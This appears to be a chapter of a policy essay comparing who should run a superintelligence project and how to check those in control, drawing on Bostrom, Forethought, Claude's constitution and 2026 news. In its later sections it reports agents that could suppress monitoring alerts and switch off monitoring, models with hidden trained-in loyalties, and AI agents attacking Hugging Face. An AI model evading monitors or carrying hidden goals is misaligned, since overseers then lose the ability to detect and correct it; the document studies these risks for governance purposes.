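The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues that it could be wrong to use geoengineering even if the only alternative were a worse climate catastrophe. Freiman (2022), in *Picking Our Poison*, disagrees, arguing that if people really must choose between the two, they ought to choose the less harmful one. Baum describes what such a catastrophe might look like. Above a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, a measure that combines heat and humidity, people can no longer cool themselves by sweating, and they die without shelter or air conditioning. In some warming scenarios, much of the world's land would sometimes pass that limit, and it would be hard to justify a refusal on principle to cool the planet to the people living there.

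Horton and Keith (2024), in *Can Solar Geoengineering Be Used as a Weapon?*, make a case for solar geoengineering that does not depend on such an emergency. They think moderate use might reduce climate hazards more than ending all emissions tomorrow could.

Freiman's argument is persuasive but conditional, and a country that wants to act alone will be quick to declare the condition met. Freiman also argues for what "we" ought to do without settling who "we" are. Mary Church of the Center for International Environmental Law, quoted by Young, warns that deployment would create winners and losers. Even if deployment were the lesser evil for the world as a whole, it could be worse than the alternative for a country that lost its rain, and a single operator would have no right to make that choice for that country.

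Iseman answers that nobody asked his permission before warming the planet either. This would be a powerful argument from a country that the sea is slowly covering, but it is much weaker from a company that sells credits, or from the owner of an AI who has decided what is best for everyone.

Consent also has a practical safety benefit. A country that regarded the flights as an attack might sabotage the airfields or shoot down the aircraft. If that stopped the flights after decades of cooling, it would cause the termination shock. An operator that ignored the objections of other powerful countries would therefore make the programme more dangerous for everyone, however good its AI was at choosing the dose.

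## Choosing who should run the project

People who propose building superintelligence to solve climate change often assume that their own company or country would run it. The main options are one national project, competing firms, an international project, releasing the models to everyone, and building no general system for now.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can stop it | How strong the race is | How secure the models are | Who benefits |
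|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | The head of government and a few officials | Those officials, and courts or legislators who know enough | Weaker at home, perhaps stronger abroad | Well guarded, but a tempting target | That country, then its allies |
| Competing firms | Boards and large investors | Each firm for itself, the host government for all | Strong | Uneven | Shareholders and paying customers |
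| International project | Member states, with the largest usually in the lead | Depends on the votes and on where the computers are | Weaker among members, uncertain with outsiders | Good, if the members cooperate | Members, and outsiders who accept the rules |
| Wide release | Anyone with enough chips | Nobody | Strong, but leads are short | Not secure at all | Anyone with enough chips |
| No general system for now | Regulators | Regulators | Weak, if rivals comply | Fewer dangerous models to steal | Users of specialised tools |

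Each arrangement comes in better and worse versions, so a bad international project could easily be more dangerous than a well-regulated company.

### The case for one national project

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the American government should lead the work on superintelligence. His central premise is that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). He concludes that the United States and its allies must have it before China does.

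He thinks start-ups cannot protect their models from Chinese spies, so a private company could lose its lead overnight. The government has security services, a chain of command and constitutional checks that are more than two centuries old. A lead of a year or two, rather than two months, would also let a national project slow down when the work became most dangerous. Once safely ahead, the United States could offer other countries a share of the benefits if they agreed not to build their own system.

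The idea has some official support. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Genesis Mission makes the same comparison but is much milder so far.

Another argument for a single leader doesn't depend on China. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that advanced AI might make it cheap to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Stopping everyone from building it could require extreme surveillance and cooperation. They therefore suggest it might be better to let one actor gain a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world in an emergency. They also suggest improving global governance, which would be safer if it worked, because an actor strong enough to stop every dangerous project on Earth could also stop harmless ones.

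### What a merger would change

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar tentatively conclude that merging the Western AGI projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, but it might intensify the race with China. The Chinese government could merge its own laboratories, spy more, or blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The American project would have more computing power, but also more bureaucracy and fewer independent ideas. If the project's purpose was to beat China, its leaders would find it politically difficult to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

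The effect on security is uncertain too. There would be fewer systems to protect, and the government's best experts could help protect them. But thieves would have a stronger motive, and a very large project has many employees and buildings to secure. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the government could instead require several companies to meet a high security standard.

They are more confident about the effect on power. A merger would eliminate rival companies, whose employees have the expertise to notice malpractice and a commercial reason to expose it. A president can't be close to five AI companies at once, but could be very close to one. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI.

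A government could try to prevent this by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. Davidson and Hadshar reply that the government could reverse this policy. A company with competitors, by contrast, shares its products because it would go bankrupt otherwise.

They call their paper a rough research note and warn that nobody should be very confident that a merger would be good. Their uncertainty applies equally to the view that a merger would be bad. If the companies' security turned out to be hopeless, for example, having several projects might give China several chances to steal the same technology.

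### Whether a race makes sense

Katzke and Futerman accept Aschenbrenner's premise for the sake of argument and try to show that, if it is true, a race would be self-defeating. To win, a state would have to survive three dangers, one after another.

A country racing to build superintelligence would first have to avoid a war. If superintelligence could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have good reason to attack the data centres before the project was complete. A rival that hadn't noticed the danger might hold back, but then nobody would need to race against it. The leader could try to work in secret, but data centres use too much electricity and too many chips to hide. The rival might also hold back because it expected to win, but that would mean a close race with no time for safety. Keeping out the rival's spies would protect the project's lead but make a missile attack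 more tempting. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

The state would then have to keep control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage only if it improves extremely fast, because otherwise rivals could keep up. But fast improvement leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the AI.

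Finally, the state would have to remain a democracy. The few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies could also use it to overpower their fellow citizens. A country that entered the race to protect democracy might therefore lose its own democracy if it won.

Katzke and Futerman use game theory to explain why states might still cooperate. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. They get 10 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table mistakenly swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did.) This is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same.

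Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* points on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so each side would need very little trust in the other.

But this result depends on victory being worth so little. If the only racer got 9 points instead of 2, a state would need to be at least 50% sure that its rival would not race before holding back made sense. If the only racer got more than 10, racing would always be better, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner and his critics therefore disagree mainly about what the winner would get. He expects a safer world led by democracies, while they expect a high chance of war, disaster or dictatorship.

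In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Inspections that cut the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision. Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That seems optimistic, since companies develop their best models on the same kinds of chips that serve ordinary customers. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

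All of this applies to the case where AI gives one project a sudden and decisive advantage. If AI instead improves gradually and rivals stay close behind, a race is less dangerous, but a national project also has much less to gain from it.

### Competing firms with shareholders everywhere

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests improving the present race between firms instead of replacing it. Under his model, anyone in the world could buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. Foreign governments could invest too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate safety but promise not to nationalise the companies. Some data centres would be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host broke that promise.

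He argues that property law is older and more reliable than any institution governments could hastily invent for AGI. If rich and powerful people in many countries owned shares, they would have a personal reason to defend the arrangement. A Chinese fund that owned part of an American company might also be a little less desperate to beat it.

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare how unequal ownership would be. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. For an American national project he gets 0.96, even if all Americans have equal stakes, because 95.8% of the world's people would have none. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. This is a fair objection to the assumption that a government project would represent humanity, but ownership would be extremely unequal in both cases.

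Ownership also differs from control. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. He says the numbers are illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely. But if 0.1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the owners of that 0.1% would hold half the votes. A few founders could then run a company that millions of people owned.

Bostrom also leaves open whether there should be several companies or one. With several, a company that refuses to sell a harmful product may simply lose the business to a competitor. In the single-company version, governments could hold back the company's rivals and let it buy them, which would bring back most of the dangers of a national project. One check would remain, because the company and the host government would both have to agree to a plan, whereas a government running the project itself could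 act alone.

The model has a familiar weakness for climate work, because shareholders want profits and carbon removal makes none. Bostrom suggests that the company could have a legal duty to pursue a public benefit, and that other governments could sue if it neglected that duty. A farmer in Bangladesh would have almost no influence as a shareholder, though a charity or government could buy shares on the farmer's behalf. Bostrom replies that the farmer would probably have even less influence under the realistic alternatives.

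### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would inspect every country, and no government could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

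The Soviet Union instead wanted a ban on the bombs first and inspections later. It also refused to give up its veto. In its view, the plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the Americans kept their weapons for an unknown number of years. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

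Mistrust might have defeated any plan, since Stalin was already building a bomb. But the argument over who should give up their advantage first would come up again with AI. It should be easier to settle before anyone has a superintelligence, because nobody would have to surrender one. In other ways, AI is harder to control than atomic weapons. Governments ran the atomic programmes, while private companies own most AI data centres. Spies can also copy AI models, which they could not do with uranium mines. The closest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chip, which only a few companies can make.

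### A shared laboratory or a monopoly

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a more successful example of cooperation. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954. Each member has one vote on its council, and richer members pay more. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available.

A "CERN for AI" would suit specialised climate research very well, because the members could share expensive computers and publish the models. It would suit superintelligence less well, because publishing the models would give every outsider the same capabilities, and keeping them secret would remove the openness that makes CERN easy to trust. Particle physics also gives CERN's members little power over each other, which helps to explain why they accept equal votes.

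Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a much stricter design in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else, keep the work highly secure and share the benefits fairly among themselves. Companies could still build narrow AI, including climate tools.

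This would end the race if it worked, but it would also leave no rival able to check the consortium, so the consortium's voting rules would matter more than those of any existing international body. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis set aside how governments might agree to the moratorium, although Baruch's plan failed because governments could not agree on it.

### How Intelsat shared power

Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, shows that a leading country will sometimes share a strategic technology. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States was ahead in these satellites but chose an international system before asking its allies what they wanted. It wanted to win a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the space race, gain influence in developing countries, and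 avoid a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T.

In 1964 the United States signed an interim agreement with several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Each member's share of the votes depended on its use of the system. The United States had just over 60% at first and was guaranteed at least 50.5%, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it needed a further 12.5% of the votes from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, the requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days, so Europe could delay them but not block them. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

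Intelsat's network reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. Members received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information. The United States had promised to renegotiate, and the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped its share of the votes at 40%. An American company also stopped managing the system. Competition and the end of the Cold War later made Intelsat less useful to its richer members, who privatised it in 2001.

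Forethought acknowledges that AGI has higher stakes and more military uses than Intelsat's satellites did. The superpowers' armed forces had their own satellites, so nobody had to trust Intelsat with national defence. Governments were also more involved in satellites than they have been in AI. However, the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, which strengthens the comparison. For example, the machines that make the most advanced chips come from the Netherlands.

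### A treaty for an AGI version of Intelsat

The philosopher William MacAskill draws on this history to draft a treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build the AGI and ban all other frontier training in their countries. China could join later, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely.

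The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would need the support of at least five of the other founders. It could veto any major decision, since the other members could not reach two-thirds of the votes without it.

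The way votes are counted could weaken these limits. Companies and countries that join later can buy 23% of the shares, but only countries can vote. If companies bought all 23% and the treaty counted only the remaining shares, the American share of the vote would rise from 52% to 52/77, or about 68%. The United States would then have a two-thirds majority by itself, leaving the agreement of the founders as the only real check.

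Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to some of its AI, a promise to respect their sovereignty and part of a 10% block of shares. They would split half of that block equally and the other half by population. If every country qualified, India, with nearly 18% of the world's people, would receive about 0.9% of the project. A seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment. MacAskill admits that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world, but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to control by one country.

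He also proposes physical safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. Each founder would hold an encrypted part of the model, and nobody could use the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These safeguards would be much harder to ignore than a vote. But if the AI were running something that must never stop, such as solar geoengineering, a dispute over votes could shut it down and cause a termination shock. The project would be safer if it gave people designs and forecasts and left them to run the equipment.

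The plan might also speed up AGI, because MacAskill wants the project to pay for training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts that risk to gain a lead large enough to allow pauses. He considers a UN project more legitimate but less feasible, partly because the Security Council could block it, as Baruch feared.

The biggest problem is the renegotiation. As with Intelsat, the first treaty is temporary, and the members must replace it within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. This matters because, as Forethought's *AGI and World Government* explains, the first successful project might gradually become a world government. A country that already had most of the control over a superintelligence might be able to force the other members to accept a worse deal, which the Americans couldn't have done with satellites when they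 gave up their majority in Intelsat. The other founders would have the most bargaining power before the AI existed, so they should insist that the first treaty include the later cut in the American vote.

A less restrictive project would stop outsiders only from developing the most dangerous capabilities. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests limiting AI that can do AI research while encouraging helpful uses such as forecasting. If that were technically possible, companies could keep improving climate models and battery research without joining the project.

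### Releasing the models to everyone

Releasing a model's weights widely is the best protection against an owner who wants to withhold a useful climate technology. A laboratory in Nairobi could use an open-weight model to design batteries without permission from the US government or a company in California, though the countries and companies with the most chips would still gain the most.

The trouble is that any of the model's users could try to build a weapon with it. If *N* groups can run a dangerous model and each has a yearly chance *q* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so in a year is:

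1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

Suppose *q* is 1 in 100,000. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then about 0.01% with ten groups and about 10% with 10,000. Real groups vary a lot, and good defences could reduce *q* for all of them, but the example shows why people who worry about cheap weapons want fewer owners. Their concern is reasonable, and so is that of people who want more owners because they worry about tyranny.

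The best compromise may be to release a model only after testers have had time to study it, and never if it makes mass killing easy. Governments and companies could also share information without sharing the model. Axios' *First look* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six people behind *AI 2040*, wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work.

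### Building no general system for now

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues that governments should prevent AGI and superintelligence until people know how to control them. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence in one system, and that a program with only one or two of these traits can be extremely useful and remain a tool. He would legally limit the computing power companies may use to train and run AI, and make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three traits.

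The savings estimated by the IEA and Stern's team would still be available, but the world would lose, or at least postpone, any breakthroughs a general system might have made.

Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the limits because so few companies make advanced chips, and he suggests building some of the controls into the chips. But a government that could remotely disable chips used to break the rules might also disable an opponent's chips. A plan to avoid concentrated power would therefore have to prevent any one government from being able to disable chips on its own.

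The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan would delay superintelligence instead of banning it. According to Axios, it would require the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", so that companies in several countries could progress slowly instead of racing in secret. The plan does more than most to address the danger of a small group gaining control, but it needs the kind of agreement that failed in 1946. Kokotajlo concedes that his audience will probably not listen.

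US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on September 23, 2026, that would go further (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new department had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, and some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. Employees of several AI companies support the bill, but Cappelletti gives it little chance in a Republican Congress.

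The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first part of this definition is vague, since some AI already proves theorems that human experts had failed to prove. The department would be part of the Cabinet, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A president can normally dismiss Cabinet secretaries, so one person could end up with nearly all the power to approve or block every advanced AI in the country. An independent commission would be safer in that respect.

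### How a pause could concentrate power

Bostrom, who favours at most a short pause late in development, lists many ways a pause could go wrong, two of which concern control. If a ban exempted national security, AI development would move from companies to the military, which would be less open and more interested in destructive uses, and the risk of a coup would rise. A government that had to stop everyone from building AI would also need a strong apparatus to watch people and punish violators, which could push society towards totalitarianism.

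Both risks vary with the type of pause. A leading company could pause on its own until a rival caught up, which would need no new authority. But leads are only a few months long, so the pause would be short. A national moratorium could last longer but would increase the danger of militarisation. An international ban with proper inspections might prevent secret military work, but it would need the strongest enforcement. Bostrom also fears that such a ban could become permanent because nobody would be free to continue elsewhere.

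These are good reasons to read a moratorium carefully, starting with whether it exempts the military. They are weaker reasons to reject every moratorium, because a race can also lead to military control and surveillance. Inspecting a few hundred very large data centres would be far less intrusive than watching what everyone does on a laptop. But those inspections could become insufficient if better software allowed people to train dangerous models on ordinary computers.

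A shorter pause might avoid some of these problems. One of the Forethought proposals would have the United States stop frontier development for a month when AI reached an agreed threshold, while governments drafted treaties. That would leave little time for a bureaucracy to grow but also little time to negotiate, given that the permanent agreement for Intelsat took about two years.

### How the choice depends on the main fear

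Someone who mainly fears an autocratic rival will be drawn to a national project, or to a group of democracies with a large lead. Torges estimates the risk of control by a small group at 23%, with about 6 percentage points coming from an autocracy overtaking the democracies and 17 from all other routes. If a national project halved the first danger, it would lower the total by 3 points. The total would still rise if the project also increased the risk from the other routes by more than about 18%, or about 3 points.

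That is a small increase for a project that would remove every domestic competitor. Someone who thought a foreign autocracy twice as bad as a dictatorship at home could accept an increase of about 35%. The project would also have to avoid provoking China into a similar merger, because a Chinese merger could eliminate the saving. A coalition like MacAskill's looks better than a purely national project on this test, because it keeps much of the lead and gives other democracies a way to resist an American dictator.

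If the main fear is a seizure of power at home, several regulated companies are better than one project, especially if they have foreign shareholders and data centres in more than one country. Releasing older or less dangerous models would also help. An international project could be even better if the foreign kill switches worked; otherwise it would be a national project with foreign money. A moratorium would help only if it also applied to the army.

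Competing firms and wide release are the least attractive choices for people who mainly fear an unsafe race. A verified slowdown would address the problem most directly. The question is how much extra power its enforcers would gain, and the earlier formula for the value of a launch gives a rough answer. The same illustrative numbers assume a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe and a 23% chance of control by a small group, which is counted as half as good as shared control. With these numbers, the launch is worth 0.80.

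If a slowdown cut the risk of catastrophe to 5%, it would be worthwhile as long as enforcement didn't raise the chance of small-group control above about 32%. For someone who considers such control as bad as extinction, the limit is about 27%. Using inspectors from several rival countries might well keep the chance below both limits, but relying on a single national agency with its own secret AI programme might push it above them.

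## Limits on those in control and how to test them

Every arrangement for running a superintelligence project, including a slowdown with inspectors, relies on safeguards to stop the people in charge from misusing it. Most safeguards work only as long as those people want them to. A simple test of a limit is whether the person it is meant to bind could remove it within a week without anyone's permission, and whether outsiders would notice.

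| Limit | How it works | Who enforces it | How it fails | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charters and ownership rules | Someone else holds the votes to dismiss managers or block a sale | Directors, courts, attorneys general | The overseers and managers are the same people | The owners amend a rule shortly before it would cost them something |
| Published rules for model behaviour | The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests | The developer | The model disobeys, or the owner trains another version | The strongest internal models have no published rules |
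| Independent audits | Outsiders inspect models, data and records | The auditor, and whoever can act on the findings | The owner picks the auditor or restricts access | The auditor cannot see the training data |
| Shared capabilities | Several parties can use the same models | Recipients, through contracts | The owner keeps the best model back | The gap between internal and shared models grows |
| Legislative oversight | Committees demand information and control budgets | Legislators and courts | Secrecy, party loyalty or lack of expertise | Legislators learn about major systems from the news |
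| Protection for staff | The law forbids punishing people who report dangers | Courts and regulators | The employer calls the report a breach of confidence, or AI replaces the staff | Staff stop raising concerns |
| Promises to share gains | A contract commits the owner in advance | Recipients, in court | The owner hides the gains or renegotiates | The terms change as the gains come closer |

Charters have the longest record so far, and it is mixed. OpenAI's nonprofit kept its votes in 2025 because two attorneys general insisted, but the company removed an earlier limit on profits. When OpenAI began taking outside investment in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised the rest to the nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit a large stake. The cap would have mattered only if OpenAI became enormously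 valuable, and the company dropped it when that began to look possible. A charter is a more convincing limit when changing it requires the consent of someone the change would hurt.

### Rules built into a model

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. Even if AI systems replace soldiers and officials, such rules could preserve the chance that a subordinate refuses an order.

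In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's rules for its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith count a takeover by a group of people, explicitly including Anthropic and its employees, among the most catastrophic outcomes. The company tells the models to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, quotes this passage and calls the constitution the most sophisticated document of its kind.

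OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In versions from late 2025, the company promises not to allow the use of its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. The promise covers what OpenAI will permit, so it offers less protection if OpenAI's own leaders are the problem.

A rule of this kind protects the public only if the model follows it. If a model refuses 99% of requests to help with a coup, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting help at least once. Developers can catch persistent attempts by reviewing records of use, but one bad response may be enough if the model controls weapons. Models also still disobey their developers. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally could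 suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring.

A model that follows its rules perfectly is little protection if its owner can quietly change them. Anthropic tells Claude that it may refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent, but must not resist when the company's official processes decide to retrain it or shut it down. This makes sense because training is unreliable and people need to be able to correct a model that has turned out badly. But the same power lets the company's leaders remove a refusal they dislike. Claude's constitution partly addresses this by telling Claude not to treat people who bypass Anthropic's official processes as legitimate. That would help against a rogue employee, but much less against leaders who control those processes.

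Askell and Carlsmith wrote Claude's constitution for Anthropic's general-access models and acknowledge that some specialised models do not fully fit it. They expect to revise it, possibly in important ways. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that the constitution does not name who may change it or who must approve changes, but accepts that it is too early to make amendment difficult. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* adds that the constitution is in practice a training tool and does not create legal liability. An article in Lawfare says the real power lies with the company that builds and configures the model.

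Developers could make it harder to change a model secretly. Davidson and colleagues suggest computing a short code, or digital fingerprint, from all of a model's parameters straight after training and storing copies of the code in several safe places. Changing even one parameter would almost certainly change the code, so an inspector could check that the model an army runs is the one that auditors tested. The fingerprint would not reveal a hidden loyalty that someone had trained into the model beforehand, or a second model running on other chips. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want different teams to write the model's rules, turn them into training data and train the model, so that nobody controls every stage.

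### What an auditor needs to see

An audit for hidden loyalties checks whether a model has goals that its developer has not disclosed. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. An audit by someone with only a customer's access should therefore provide little reassurance.

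In an essay of November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that the law go further and require all frontier developers to admit evaluators with "employee-like access", according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Under his proposal, the government could also block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) supports both ideas in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he sees "many huge problems" with the power to block. One problem is that a president who controlled the agency could use it to stop rivals and spare a friendly company. Amodei asks for a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions, and courts would also need the power to review them.

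Auditors can check how companies use computing power as well as the models themselves. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their chips and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In the paper's example, 64% of computing power goes to making AI more capable, 19% to serving customers and 4% to other research. Such a disclosure could expose a large secret project, but probably not a small adjustment to a finished model, which takes far less computing power.

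Good records also create legal risk. Davidson and colleagues note that courts could order a company to hand over its logs, so a company that records its mistakes carefully may give its opponents more evidence than one that keeps poor records. A law that required the same logs from every developer would reduce the advantage of keeping poor records.

### Which safeguards depend on goodwill

The coups report by Davidson and colleagues proposes setting rules for using AI, enforcing them with technical measures, and giving several parties enough information and power to object. They admit that a leader intent on seizing power could remove many of these safeguards.

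| Safeguard | Who could remove it | Whose goodwill it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained to follow the law and refuse to insert hidden loyalties | The developer | The developer's leaders |
| Guardrails, outside attempts to break them, and audits | The developer, unless a law or contract requires them | The developer's leaders |
| Security that binds senior executives too | The developer, though its engineers might notice | Mostly the developer's leaders |
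| Terms of use in government contracts | The company and the government together | Neither side's, as long as they disagree |
| Reports to auditors and legislators from all major parties | The developer or the executive, against opposition | Partly both |
| Sharing advanced capabilities | The developer, by withholding its next model | The developer's leaders, unless a contract covers future models |
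| Several suppliers of military AI, and no single commander for most of it | The government | The head of government |
| Government oversight of developers | The government | The head of government, but not the company |

Contracts are the most promising safeguard against a company or a government acting alone. A company can refuse to let an army use its AI against domestic opponents, and the government cannot change that term by itself. But the protection disappears if a president and a chief executive work together, because they can change the contract whenever they like. A safeguard against this therefore has to involve someone outside the deal. Torges estimates that such cooperation is one of the two largest routes to control by a small group.

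A legislature is the obvious body to oversee the people in control. For a single national project, Davidson and colleagues suggest that legislators might approve appointments to the top positions and some of the most dangerous decisions. Committees could also demand documents and attach conditions to funding. They would need their own technical staff, since a committee that relies on the project to explain its reports can't tell when an explanation leaves something out. If one party controls both the legislature and the executive, its members may prefer not to ask questions, so the minority party needs direct access to the project's information.

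Sharing AI capabilities gives outsiders the means to check what they are told, but some capabilities are unsafe to share. Davidson and colleagues would widely share AI that gives strategic advice, and would share hacking abilities first with the people who defend important systems. They would not make military AI widely available, but would have several public bodies oversee it. They would give employees and auditors the AI that does AI research, since they might need it to detect a loyalty that similar AI had hidden.

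For weapons, they also propose off-switches that do not depend on the AI's judgement, and a requirement that several people approve orders. These safeguards would still work if the AI's training failed. But the government would have to put them in place before buying the weapons in large numbers, and at that point it might be hurrying to keep up with a rival.

Safeguards that a determined leader could remove are still worth having. Davidson and colleagues expect many people to seize power only if an easy opportunity appears. An executive who would have to dismiss the security team, replace the auditor and explain both to the board may never start. Safeguards that take little money or time are also harder to abolish on the pretext of efficiency. This argument is persuasive about leaders who drift towards taking power, but much less so about those who have already decided to.

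### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Staff are often the first to know a safeguard has failed. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

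The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, the independent nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He replies that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. All three fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement.

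Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company needs to protect its secrets from rivals and spies, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. But OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the breach and chose the punishment, so even a fair decision is hard for anyone else to verify. A company and an evaluator could agree in writing, before the evaluator arrives, on what staff may disclose. They could also let an outside arbitrator settle disputes before anyone loses a job.

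Existing law offers only part of this protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, forbids developers to punish certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. It does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR. The act also defines catastrophic risk mainly through deaths and damage to property, so an employee who discovered a plan to give a chief executive secret control over government AI might struggle to show that the report qualifies. Legislators could extend the act to cover reports to private evaluators and reports about plans of this kind.

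Even strong protections for staff lose value if AI replaces them. Davidson and colleagues therefore want human employees to keep influence over development after the company no longer needs their labour, and they want AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. The second proposal faces the earlier difficulty, because the developer could train the systems not to send alerts.

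### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint describes about 700 AI agents attacking Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for interfering with a community's shared rights.

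OpenAI responds that the state has singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesperson told Boone the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the Attorney General.

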